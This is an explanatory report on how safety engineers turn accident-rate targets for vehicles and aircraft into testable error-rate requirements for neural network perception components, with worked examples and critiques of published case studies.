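# From accident-rate targets to neural network robustness: how safety requirements are derived and why the mapping is often indirect

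## What accident-rate targets and robustness measures each describe

Safety requirements for cars, aircraft and trains usually begin with a limit on how often operating the whole machine may injure or kill someone. Many of these machines now contain neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from example data. Engineers test a network on its own long before the machine carries people, so someone has to work out what the network must achieve for the whole machine to stay within its limit. The methods for doing this are new, and most have gaps.

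A driverless shuttle might use a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. Its safety limit might be no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. A robustness test might show that, on 70 per cent of the test images, the network still detects the pedestrian after any change of up to 2 brightness steps, out of 255, in every pixel. The limit is measured in deaths per hour and depends on streets, brakes and passengers as much as on the camera, while the test result is a share of a set of images. An *AI safety requirement*, a testable demand on the network that should keep the shuttle within its limit, needs a calculation that connects the two.

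### How much risk is tolerable

A *risk acceptance criterion* sets how much risk from the whole system is tolerable. There are several traditions for setting such criteria, and criteria from different traditions do not convert neatly into one another.

*Positive risk balance* compares a new system with what it replaces. An automated car meets this criterion if it does less harm overall than people driving the same trips. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated driving. Because the criterion concerns total harm, a car that kills fewer motorway drivers but more cyclists could still meet it. The result also depends on whether the comparison includes drunk and sleepy drivers.

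*As low as reasonably practicable* comes from British law on safety at work. Anyone who runs a hazardous activity must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable in nearly all circumstances, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these bounds, whether a risk is acceptable depends on which further measures exist and what they cost, rather than on a fixed number.

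*Minimum endogenous mortality*, which the European railway standard EN 50126 describes, starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year for children between 5 and 15. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵ per person per year. Someone who spends 500 hours a year on board may therefore face a added risk of death of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If forty such people share a bus, and only passengers are at risk, the bus may cause at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. An hourly limit per person and an hourly limit per vehicle can therefore differ by more than a factor of ten even when they express the same safety requirement.

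Aviation regulators set lower probability limits for failures with more severe effects. The European guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, allows a failure condition with major effects, such as a significant loss of safety margin, an average probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous effects, which include serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones, which usually means the loss of the aircraft. The catastrophic limit came from past records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. Regulators then assumed by convention, without counting, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, which left 10⁻⁹ for each. Each condition's share is a *failure budget*,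 the portion of a system-level target that engineers allot to one part of the system.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users greater than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, which amounts to a positive risk balance. The only figure it gives, in a footnote, is an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At an average of 40 km/h, that is one death per 400 million kilometres.

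The figure is not binding. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, call the footnote "merely one example" and leave the criterion to the manufacturer, who may measure deaths per kilometre or per trip, injuries, collisions or even impact energy. They also note that 10⁻⁷ reflects average accident data and leaves out the performance of competent and careful drivers, which manufacturers must consider where data exist. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, reprint a stricter condition under which the manufacturer must show no increase in risk both overall and for each safety-relevant scenario, so safer motorway driving cannot offset more deaths at crossings. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*,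 added rules for automated valet parking and left the footnote unchanged.

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules that require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley examined the draft in March and found general demands, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no objective, quantitative performance requirements (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The performance level of a competent driver has not yet been quantified either. A British proposal of May 2026, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines that level, using either a model of a reference driver or a comparison of behaviour.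 For road vehicles, the derivation of safety requirements therefore starts from a figure that the manufacturer chooses and has to justify.

### Dividing a target among kinds of incident

A death rate for the whole vehicle is too coarse to design against, so carmakers usually refine it by listing every hazard in every driving situation and rating each combination. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue that this method fails for automated driving because the list of situations is practically endless and the vehicle's own decisions determine which ones it meets. They give the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s². For a human driver who expects full brakes, engineers can estimate how often that will be too little. An automated vehicle that detects the fault can slow down and keep its distance, and if its designers have set it to treat braking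 above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will rarely need more than 4 m/s² anyway.

Warg and colleagues therefore budget outcomes and leave situations out of the top-level requirements. First they define *consequence classes*, such as death or severe injury, and give each a maximum frequency. They also allow classes for lesser trouble, such as dented bodywork or forcing another driver to brake hard. Next they sort every conceivable incident into types, using a scheme in which each incident falls into exactly one type, so that nothing can be missing from the list. Each type gets its own maximum frequency and becomes one safety goal. The budget balances if, for every consequence class νⱼ,

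f(νⱼ, I₁) + f(νⱼ, I₂) + … + f(νⱼ, Iₙ) < f_acceptable(νⱼ)

where f(νⱼ, Iₖ) is the frequency with which incidents of type Iₖ lead to consequence νⱼ.

The table below applies this to the shuttle. All its figures are invented except the limit on deaths, which is the European 10⁻⁷, assuming one death per fatal collision. The limit on severe injuries is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The split at 10 km/h follows an illustration by Warg and colleagues, who suggest dividing types where the likelihood of severe injury rises quickly.

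| Incident type | Permitted per hour | Share fatal | Deaths per hour | Share severe | Severe injuries per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits pedestrian below 10 km/h | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hits pedestrian at 10 km/h or more | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 20% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 40% | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Any other collision | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 20% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sum | | | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

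Both sums stay under their limits, and the addition is valid as long as the types do not overlap. The shares are the weak point because they are claims about injuries in collisions that this vehicle has not had. Warg and colleagues think traffic research and accident databases can support the shares, and they leave the level of the limits to society and the state of the art. Every row still concerns the shuttle hitting something, and the camera's neural network does not appear in the table.

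### The chain from exposure to harm

To reach the network, engineers have to break a row open. In its simplest form the calculation is a product of four terms:

rate of harm = rate of exposure × P(dangerous error, given exposure) × P(nothing corrects it, given the error) × P(harm, given no correction)

The second row of the table is an example, again with invented numbers. A pedestrian steps out and forces the shuttle to brake once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. In 1 of 1,000 such encounters, the detector misses the pedestrian for too long. In 1 of 100 of those misses, nothing else, such as a second sensor or the pedestrian jumping back, prevents the impact. Of these impacts, 1 in 5 is fatal.

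0.02 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour

2 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.2 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour

The collision rate exactly uses up what the table permits.

Each probability in the product is conditional on the terms before it, and this is where such calculations most easily go wrong. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, gives an example with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues put the failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If failures are independent, the vote fails with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing only the combined system would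 take about 100,000 faultless stops to support the same figure. But if one encounter in 10,000 happens in weather that blinds two sensors at once, that alone makes the vote fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴, nine times the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters would most likely include no such weather.

The first term is not fixed either. A shuttle that slows down beside parked cars has fewer encounters in which it must brake hard. Warg and colleagues make this point about braking.

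Robustness to small pixel changes is not among the four terms. If the developer retrains the detector and the share of test images on which it withstands the 2-step change rises from 40 to 70 per cent, that improvement alone does not change the product. The death rate would double to 8 × 10⁻⁸ if the retrained detector missed 2 pedestrians in 1,000 instead of 1, and would halve if it missed 1 in 2,000. The developer would have to measure the new miss rate by experiment, because it cannot be inferred from the robustness score.

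### What a robustness measure contains

The reason lies in the definition. A network f has *local robustness* at an input x, for a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote a chosen measure of distance between images. A common choice is the largest change in any single pixel, so ε = 2 allows every pixel to change by up to 2 steps. For a classifier, which returns one label per image, "the same output" means the same label. A detector returns boxes around objects, so its developers must also decide how far a box may shift before they count it as lost.

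Nothing in the formula refers to what is really in the picture. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is locally robust everywhere, at any distance. *Robust accuracy* repairs this by bringing in the correct label yᵢ of each of n test images:

robust accuracy at ε = (number of test images xᵢ for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ within ε of xᵢ) ÷ n

Robust accuracy is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a single misclassified x′ near a test image makes that image count as a failure. It also doesn't depend on how likely x′ is, so a speckle pattern that no camera will ever record counts as much as ordinary sensor noise.

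*Robustness to natural variation* is a different property, which means that the network keeps the required performance under real changes such as fog, glare or a dirty lens. Low sun can turn half the pixels in an image fully white, far exceeding a 2-step limit, while a person can still make out the scene easily. Requirements for this property usually set a minimum performance, such as the share of pedestrians the network must detect at a given visibility, and do not require unchanged output.

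Which natural changes matter depends on the system's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which it is meant to function. The European Commission includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions in its definition, and requires an automated vehicle to recognise, among other things, rain, snow, fog, light intensity and road markings. The domain lists the conditions that may occur, and the *operational profile* adds how often they occur, as a probability distribution over the inputs the component receives in use. The *per-input error rate* is the probability that the network is wrong on one input drawn from that profile.

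A detector's error rate depends on how often each condition in its operational design domain occurs, as well as on which conditions the domain lists. Suppose a detector errs on 0.1 per cent of images in clear air and on 2 per cent in fog. In a town with fog 1 per cent of the time, its error rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.12 per cent. In a town with fog 10 per cent of the time, the rate is 0.29 per cent, even though the network, its robust accuracy and the operational design domain are the same in both towns.

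A per-input error rate is much closer than any robustness score to the second term of the chain, which is the number of errors per encounter with a pedestrian. Per-input and per-encounter rates still differ because an encounter may last for dozens of images, and errors on those images tend to occur together.

### Why software has levels in place of failure rates

Assigning an error rate to software departs from how safety engineers have treated it. Hardware wears out, and manufacturers can measure how often it fails, so ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, can set a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour at its strictest level. A conventional program does not wear out. It fails because someone made a mistake when writing it, and it fails every time it receives an input that triggers the mistake. Engineers have no good way to count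 the remaining mistakes, and testing cannot establish very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft.

Standards require rigour in development. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assigns each program a level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be. Level A, for catastrophic effects, has 71 objectives for planning, review and testing, while Level D has 26. ISO 26262 similarly assigns Automotive Safety Integrity Levels from A to D based on the severity of a hazard, the exposure to it and the chance that people can still control the outcome. The levels do not specify a failure probability. Both standards rely on a demanding development process to keep the number of mistakes acceptably low.

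*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the French aviation, rail and car industries, names two differences that disrupt this arrangement. Learning is stochastic, and a trained model's behaviour depends more on data than on instructions. A reviewer can compare a braking routine with its specification line by line, but learns almost nothing from reading a network's weights, and a single image exercises nearly every line of the code that runs the network. Delseny and colleagues also list three errors that come from learning itself. The chosen family of functions may not contain the right one, the training data are only a sample, and the optimisation may stop short of the best fit. Even a developer who follows every step of a good process can therefore expect the network to be wrong on some inputs.

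Once a neural network is trained and frozen, it gives the same output for the same image, like any other program. A failure probability is still useful because the images it receives vary by chance. A detector's errors are also frequent enough to count. About 3,000 independent encounters without a miss support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, while supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with the same confidence would take billions of hours. The 1 in 1,000 figure holds only for the operational profile from which the encounters came.

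### What the three ISO documents cover

ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, meaning departures from a specification that is already assumed to be safe. Werling and colleagues point out that if the specification does not require the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, such as potholes, no analysis under the standard will produce a requirement about them. They see a greater obstacle in the principle that developers resolve every error they find. For example, no current perception system can meet with certainty a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m, and thorough testing will always find violations. Developers can make these violations rarer, but the standard does not allow for a component that is occasionally wrong, except where hardware fails at random.

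ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this missing kind of hazard, in which nothing has broken but the system still perceives or decides badly. Its method is based on scenarios and repeated improvement, including after release. Werling and colleagues find that the two standards together suffice for driver assistance, where a person supervises. Engineers can cap the steering force of a lane-keeping system with a simple mechanism, leave mild drifting to the driver, and use road tests to confirm a rate such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours. From Level 3 of the industry's automation scale upwards, the driver may look away, so engineers can no longer leave such errors to the driver. For those systems, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle-level criterion down into performance that engineers can verify in each component, but Werling and colleagues write that it "stays vague on how to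 accomplish that".

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to machine learning in road vehicles, with more attention to data and tools. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that someone has already used the other two standards to turn the vehicle-level criterion into error rates or similar targets and assign them to the AI component. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years and can keep in that form for at most six.

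Werling and colleagues are not neutral, since they propose their own framework to fill the gap. Ciuffo and colleagues, in their 2024 guidance, are slightly more positive about ISO 21448. They refer manufacturers to its annexes for sampling scenarios in simulation and for how a system's architecture affects its validation. They also describe splitting a risk criterion into parts that engineers can test separately, provided that the individual shortcomings are to some degree statistically independent and cause problems only when they coincide. Engineers cannot assume that this condition holds for a camera and a lidar in the same fog.

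## Deriving a network's permitted error rate from a failure budget

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency now asks applicants to specify a link between a network's performance metrics and the safety assessment. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum, proposes such a link for networks that choose between two answers. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a whole example, from the severity of a failure to the number of test images. Pai believes that nobody had systematically related safety assessments to network performance before.

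Pai's example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A forward-facing camera films the ground, and a neural network detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues designed the system for *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). Pai altered their architecture slightly, corrected what he considers errors in their failure analysis, and kept their failure budgets so that readers could compare the results.

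### From a missed alert to a budget

The calculation starts with how bad a failure would be. Pilots are supposed to look out for signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore rated a lost or faulty alert as minor, which means it slightly reduces the safety margin or slightly increases workload. Regulators allow a minor failure an average probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour, a hundred times the limit for a major one.

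This rating depends on the network's role on the aircraft. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes three versions of a similar sign detector. Failures have minor effects in the version that only informs the pilot, but the same kind of failure can require Level A or B, the two strictest levels of software development, in the version that feeds an autonomous control system. Pai leaves automatic braking out of his calculation, so his result would not apply to an aircraft that relied on automatic braking.

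Pai next draws a fault tree, a diagram that begins with an unwanted event and branches down into the failures that could cause it. His unwanted event is a malfunction of the alert, meaning an alert when there is no sign, or no alert when there is one. Below it he places malfunctions of the cockpit warning system, random hardware failures and the network's errors. The recommended practice for aircraft excludes errors in conventional software from such trees, but Pai includes the network's errors because engineers can estimate how often they occur.

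Dmitriev and colleagues set a failure budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. For an average flight of four hours, that is 10⁻⁴ per hour, or a tenth of the whole alert's budget. They assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, so halving the per-flight figure gives the network a failure budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this budget per taxi operation, but it is easier to understand as a limit of 1 unconfirmed sign in 5,000, because the halving splits one flight's allowance between two signs.

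### Twelve images and six detections

The network has several chances to detect each sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, and the system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system examines 12 images in its detection window, which is consistent with a rate of about ten per second.

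A simple counting rule then decides whether there is a sign. If the network detects the sign in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, the system confirms it. With 7 or more misses there is no alert. If p is the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and each image is independent of the others, the probability of no alert is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7, 8, …, 12

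where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms bring the sum to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The sum reaches the full 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124.

Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 and treats 0.124 as the rate that uses up the failure budget. Because of the counting rule, the network may miss the sign in one image out of ten even though the system may miss only one sign out of 5,000.

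The permitted miss rate depends on how many detections the system needs to confirm a sign. Pai gives a range from about 0.09, if the system needs 7 detections, to about 0.18, if it needs 5. By the same formula, a system that needed only one detection could have a miss rate of 0.49 and still meet the budget. False alarms stop a designer from doing this, because they become more common as the system requires fewer detections. Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present, and he acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes his requirements too optimistic.

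### From a miss rate to a number of test images

A developer can't observe p directly. Pai shows that, for a yes-or-no task in which every mistake counts the same, the probability of failure equals the generalisation error, which is the expected error on inputs drawn from the same distribution as those in use. In this report's terms, it is the per-input error rate on images that contain a sign. The safety requirement then becomes a recall of at least 0.9 on the test images, where recall is the share of the signs present that the network detects.

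A test result can be lucky, so Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many images are enough. The inequality limits the probability, δ, that the error rate in a sample of n independent images lies further than ε from the true rate:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

He sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. This gives a test size of 7.601 ÷ 0.000288, or 26,393 images after rounding up. If a network misses exactly 10 per cent of signs in such a test, its true miss rate is, with 99.9 per cent confidence, no more than 11.2 per cent. At that rate the formula gives about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs, half the budget.

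Hoeffding's inequality does not use the shape of the distribution, so Pai calls the sample size pessimistic. He suggests the normal approximation as an alternative, which would reduce it to about 6,800. Both figures depend on the test images being independent and representative of the airports, weather and light in which the aircraft will operate.

One of his ten requirements, which limits the share of misses per sequence to 0.187, is harder to make sense of. He gets this figure by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses and dividing by 12. Three misses in 12 images exceed the limit. If the images are independent, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would have three or more misses on about one approach in nine, so the requirement can't be a limit that every sequence must meet.

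Dmitriev and colleagues had derived a permitted miss rate of 0.19 for the same system, requiring 5 detections to confirm a sign. Pai reports that they gave little justification for using a Poisson distribution, a formula for counts of rare events, and acknowledged that the binomial formula is more precise. The choice of distribution may not matter much here, because Pai's own binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, the budget before halving, for 5 detections and a miss rate of 0.19. Halving the budget lowers the limit to about 0.17, and requiring a sixth detection lowers it to 0.124. These two choices are enough to explain the whole difference between the studies.

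### When the misses come together

The formula treats the 12 images as independent draws, but the same camera takes them of the same sign, in the same light, within little more than a second. If the paint has faded or the sun is behind the sign, the network may well miss it 12 times in a row. Errors that tend to occur together are called *dependent errors*, and they can affect a single camera, as here, or different sensors at once.

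A stricter budget shows how much the result depends on independence. Suppose the budget were a million times smaller, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, as it might be if a missed sign could destroy the aircraft. The permitted miss rate would still be 0.016 per image, so an eightfold reduction in the network's miss rate would be enough to reduce the system's failure probability a millionfold. The rest of the improvement would come from multiplying small probabilities together, which is valid only if the images are independent.

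The next table applies Pai's formula to some invented cases. He does not make these calculations himself.

| How the misses fall | Average miss rate per image | Share of signs missed | Compared with the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images independent, miss rate 0.1 | 0.100 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| The same, but the network misses 1 sign in 1,000 in every image | 0.101 | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 5 times |
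| Miss rate 0.3 in rain, on 1 approach in 20, and 0.0895 otherwise | 0.100 | 1.95 × 10⁻³ | 10 times |
| The network misses 1 sign in 10 in every image and never misses the others | 0.100 | 0.1 | 500 times |

In the second row, one undetectable sign in a thousand puts the system at five times its budget, while the average miss rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.1009. A test with 26,393 images has a tolerance of 0.012, so it would not detect the change. The third row is perhaps more realistic, because no sign is impossible to detect and the images are independent once the weather is fixed. The network meets the required average miss rate of 0.1, but the system still misses ten times as many signs as the budget allows.

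Pai acknowledges that the condition does not hold, because the images form a correlated time series and the network's answers are therefore not independent. He has two replies.

One is that random behaviour lies between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, a network that is always wrong. He argues that requirements derived from random behaviour are then the minimum for any network, and that a network that meets them will also meet the budget. The last row of the table is a counterexample if he means the requirements on single images. That network has a recall of exactly 0.9 but misses one sign in ten, so a miss rate of 0.1 is not sufficient for meeting the budget. It is not necessary either, because a network that missed every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5, five times the limit, and the system would still confirm every sign, since 6 detections are enough.

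His other reply is that he uses the formula only to set requirements. Developers must verify the finished network on image sequences as they really occur, without assuming independence. This is a much better answer, mainly because the first of his ten requirements is the budget itself, so a developer who shows directly that the system misses fewer than 1 sign in 5,000 does not need the formula.

But to support a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 15,000 independent approaches without a single missed sign, and about 34,500 for 99.9 per cent confidence. Even a system that misses only 1 sign in 20,000 would pass the smaller of these tests less than half the time. Testing single images would not take much less testing, because images from one approach are not independent of each other. The developer would need nearly as many approaches as the 26,393 independent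 images required, and might as well count missed signs on those approaches instead.

The figure of 0.1 is still useful during development. A network that misses 20 per cent of images would fail to confirm about 1 sign in 250 even if the images were independent, and developers can detect that miss rate with a modest test set. But showing that a network meets this design target is only weak evidence that the system meets its budget.

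Another option is to define the requirement over a period of time from the start. In a report on a camera-based landing system by Daedalean and the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the targets include the probability of failing to detect a visible runway for more than t seconds and the probability of taking longer than t seconds to begin tracking it. Testing against these targets already captures any dependence between images. But each data point is a stretch of an approach, so developers need far more footage than they would for a test on single images.

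### Lane markings over 143 frames

For road driving, the failure budget is smaller and the sequences are longer. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) traces a safety target down to a network that finds lane markings. The car is 1.8 metres wide, drives at 31 metres per second on an American highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide, and uses a camera to stay in the middle of its lane. Its probability of failing to stay within a safe area must be less than 10⁻⁸ per hour.

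Perception gets a little under half of that budget. The car's estimate of its sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. When the network finds no markings, the tracking software may continue from earlier detections for up to 0.94 seconds. Shahbeigi and colleagues elsewhere give this limit as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

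They conclude that the network's accuracy must be at least 0.889, so it may be wrong on at most 11.1 per cent of frames. Deriving this number from an hourly rate requires an assumption about how errors follow one another, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Each case below uses their limit for the network, a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of being wrong on 143 frames in a row.

| Assumption about successive frames | Highest permitted error rate per frame |
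| --- | --- |
| Errors are independent | 0.86 |
| The probability grows by 5 per cent with each frame, as published | 0.027 |
| The same growth, but no probability exceeds 1 | 0.24 |
| Once a fault appears, it persists | no useful limit |

Only the figure of 0.027 comes from the study. The others are recalculations.

If errors are independent, the condition is p¹⁴³ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which allows p up to 0.86. A lane detector that is wrong on six frames out of seven would pass. Nobody would accept such a detector, and Shahbeigi and colleagues do not propose it, but they do seem to assume independence elsewhere. Their limit of 0.798 on the share of frames without a detection is exactly what independence gives for a run of 94 frames.

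The limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to one run of 143 frames, whereas the safety target is per hour, and at 100 frames per second a run could begin at any of 360,000 frames in an hour. Holding the expected number of such runs to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would lower the limit on p for independent errors from 0.86 to about 0.80. This correction is small because p is raised to the 143rd power, so a slightly lower p makes such a run much less likely.

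For errors that persist, Shahbeigi and colleagues use what they describe as a conservative model of exponential growth. They leave the full derivations to a later paper, but the following product reproduces their result:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Solving it gives p = 0.027, or an accuracy of 0.973. Raising the error probability with each consecutive wrong frame is reasonable, since a network that has just been wrong is more likely to be wrong again. But the factors start at 0.027 and grow by 5 per cent per frame, so they exceed 1 from the 76th frame, where they can no longer be probabilities, and end at about 27. For the study's final permitted error rate of 0.111, the product of all the factors is roughly 10⁷⁸.

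If growth stops once the probability reaches 1, the limit becomes 0.24. The flaw therefore made the published limit stricter than its own assumption required, so the error was on the safe side. Only data from real sequences can settle whether 5 per cent is the right growth rate.

The final threshold does not follow from any of these lines. An accuracy of 0.889 allows an error rate of 0.111, about four times the 0.027 that the growth model produced. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the stricter figure against safeguards elsewhere in the architecture and offline validation results, but they do not show how this leads to 0.889. The threshold may be a sensible engineering judgement, but it is not derived from the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

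The accuracy threshold has no effect because Shahbeigi and colleagues also require a recall above 0.910 and a precision (the share of reported lane markings that really exist) above 0.995. Any network that meets both requirements has an accuracy of at least 0.905, so it also passes the accuracy test. They derived the recall and precision limits from the stricter 0.027 by looking for combinations of false and missed detections that fit within it.

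They also require the average squared error in the position of correctly detected lanes to be below 0.66 metres. Squared error is measured in square metres, and an average of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres the car can tolerate for long. An average also doesn't limit how far off the network may be during one bad stretch of road, which the requirement above it addressed.

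### Faults that no average reveals

The last row of the table matters most for safety. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some failures are systematic. A certain input or a gap in the training data triggers the fault, and the network is then certain to stay wrong until something changes. They write that developers must eliminate such failures and cannot deal with them through probabilistic guarantees alone. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the safety process has to start again.

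Suppose the network loses the lane for 143 frames at one type of motorway junction, and the car drives through such a junction once every 1,000 hours. The network would be wrong on about 4 frames in every 10 million, so its accuracy would be better than 99.9999 per cent. Yet it would fail at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, 100,000 times the target for the car. Raising the required accuracy from 0.889 to 0.973, or to 0.999, would not prevent these failures.

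It is hard to see how a developer could follow the rule of restarting the process after every reproducible failure. Any error that a frozen network makes on a recorded image is reproducible, and with an accuracy threshold of 0.889 there will be many such errors. The rule needs a further criterion for telling an ordinary error from a systematic fault, such as whether the error persists when the car approaches the same place again, but the case study does not give one.

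### Requirements for each part of the domain

Shahbeigi and colleagues do offer a way to find some of these faults. They divide the operational design domain into *partial operational domains*, subdomains that differ in at least one condition, such as sun in one and rain in the other. The network must meet performance requirements in each subdomain, and together the subdomains must cover everything in the full domain that affects the network. They use "robustness" to mean maintaining performance across the subdomains, that is, under natural variation.

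Splitting the domain in this way helps with dependence. Rain usually lasts for the whole of an approach or a drive, so it is one of the reasons why errors in successive frames occur together. If wₖ is the share of approaches in subdomain k, pₖ the miss rate there, and F(pₖ) the probability of 7 or more misses in 12 images, then for the aircraft

share of signs missed = w₁F(p₁) + w₂F(p₂) + … + wₙF(pₙ)

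Putting the average miss rate into F, as Pai does, gives a different and often much smaller answer. In the earlier example with rain on 1 approach in 20, the average was 0.1 and the network passed. It would fail a separate requirement for rain, where its miss rate is 0.3. If the miss rate is at most 0.1 in both subdomains and images are independent within each, the system stays within budget.

The method accounts only for conditions that someone thought of. If the network misses 1 sign in 1,000 because the paint has faded, a split into sun and rain will not reveal the cause, because faded signs occur in both. Shahbeigi and colleagues expect to revise the subdomains as they discover new conditions.

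The number of subdomains also grows quickly. Six conditions with three values each make 729 combinations. Testing each one with Pai's 26,393 images would take more than 19 million images, which would have to be independent within each combination. To limit the number of subdomains, Shahbeigi and colleagues arrange them in a tree and leave out conditions that should not affect the network. They keep road surface, for example, but may drop air temperature. Developers record what they leave out so that others can check the decision, because a condition wrongly judged irrelevant would be missing from every later test.

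A subdomain may also need its own limit, because the same mistake is more dangerous in some conditions than in others. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey of the literature, gives the example of a missed speed limit sign, which poses less risk on an empty highway than on a busy one. An engineer could therefore allow more errors on the empty highway. The survey found little work that systematically derives requirements for networks from those for the whole system. The lane-keeping study begins to fill this gap, but it works out thresholds for only one subdomain and leaves the others for later.

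### The part of the error that belongs to robustness

Pai's derivation includes no robustness requirement. He assumes a working, well-calibrated camera, an uncorrupted video signal, and image processing that introduces no adversarial changes (those designed to fool the network). He intends to relax the assumptions about image processing later.

He does have a view on where robustness belongs. Researchers in machine learning usually treat it separately from ordinary performance. Pai argues that when a network fails on a disturbed or abnormal image, the underlying cause is that nobody described the operational design domain and its input distribution properly. Aviation standards already take this view of conventional software, where a lack of robustness counts as a defect in the requirements. Glare, dirt and unusual angles should therefore be part of the distribution from which developers calculate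 the error rate. He proposes to split that rate in two:

total error = error from a lack of robustness + error on other unseen images

The total may not exceed 0.124. Suppose that 5 per cent of images have dirt on the lens and that the network misses the sign in 40 per cent of these because of the dirt. Dirt then contributes 0.02 to the total, which leaves 0.104 for everything else. An engineer doing this calculation has to know how often dirty images occur and how often the network fails on them, and a robust accuracy score provides neither number.

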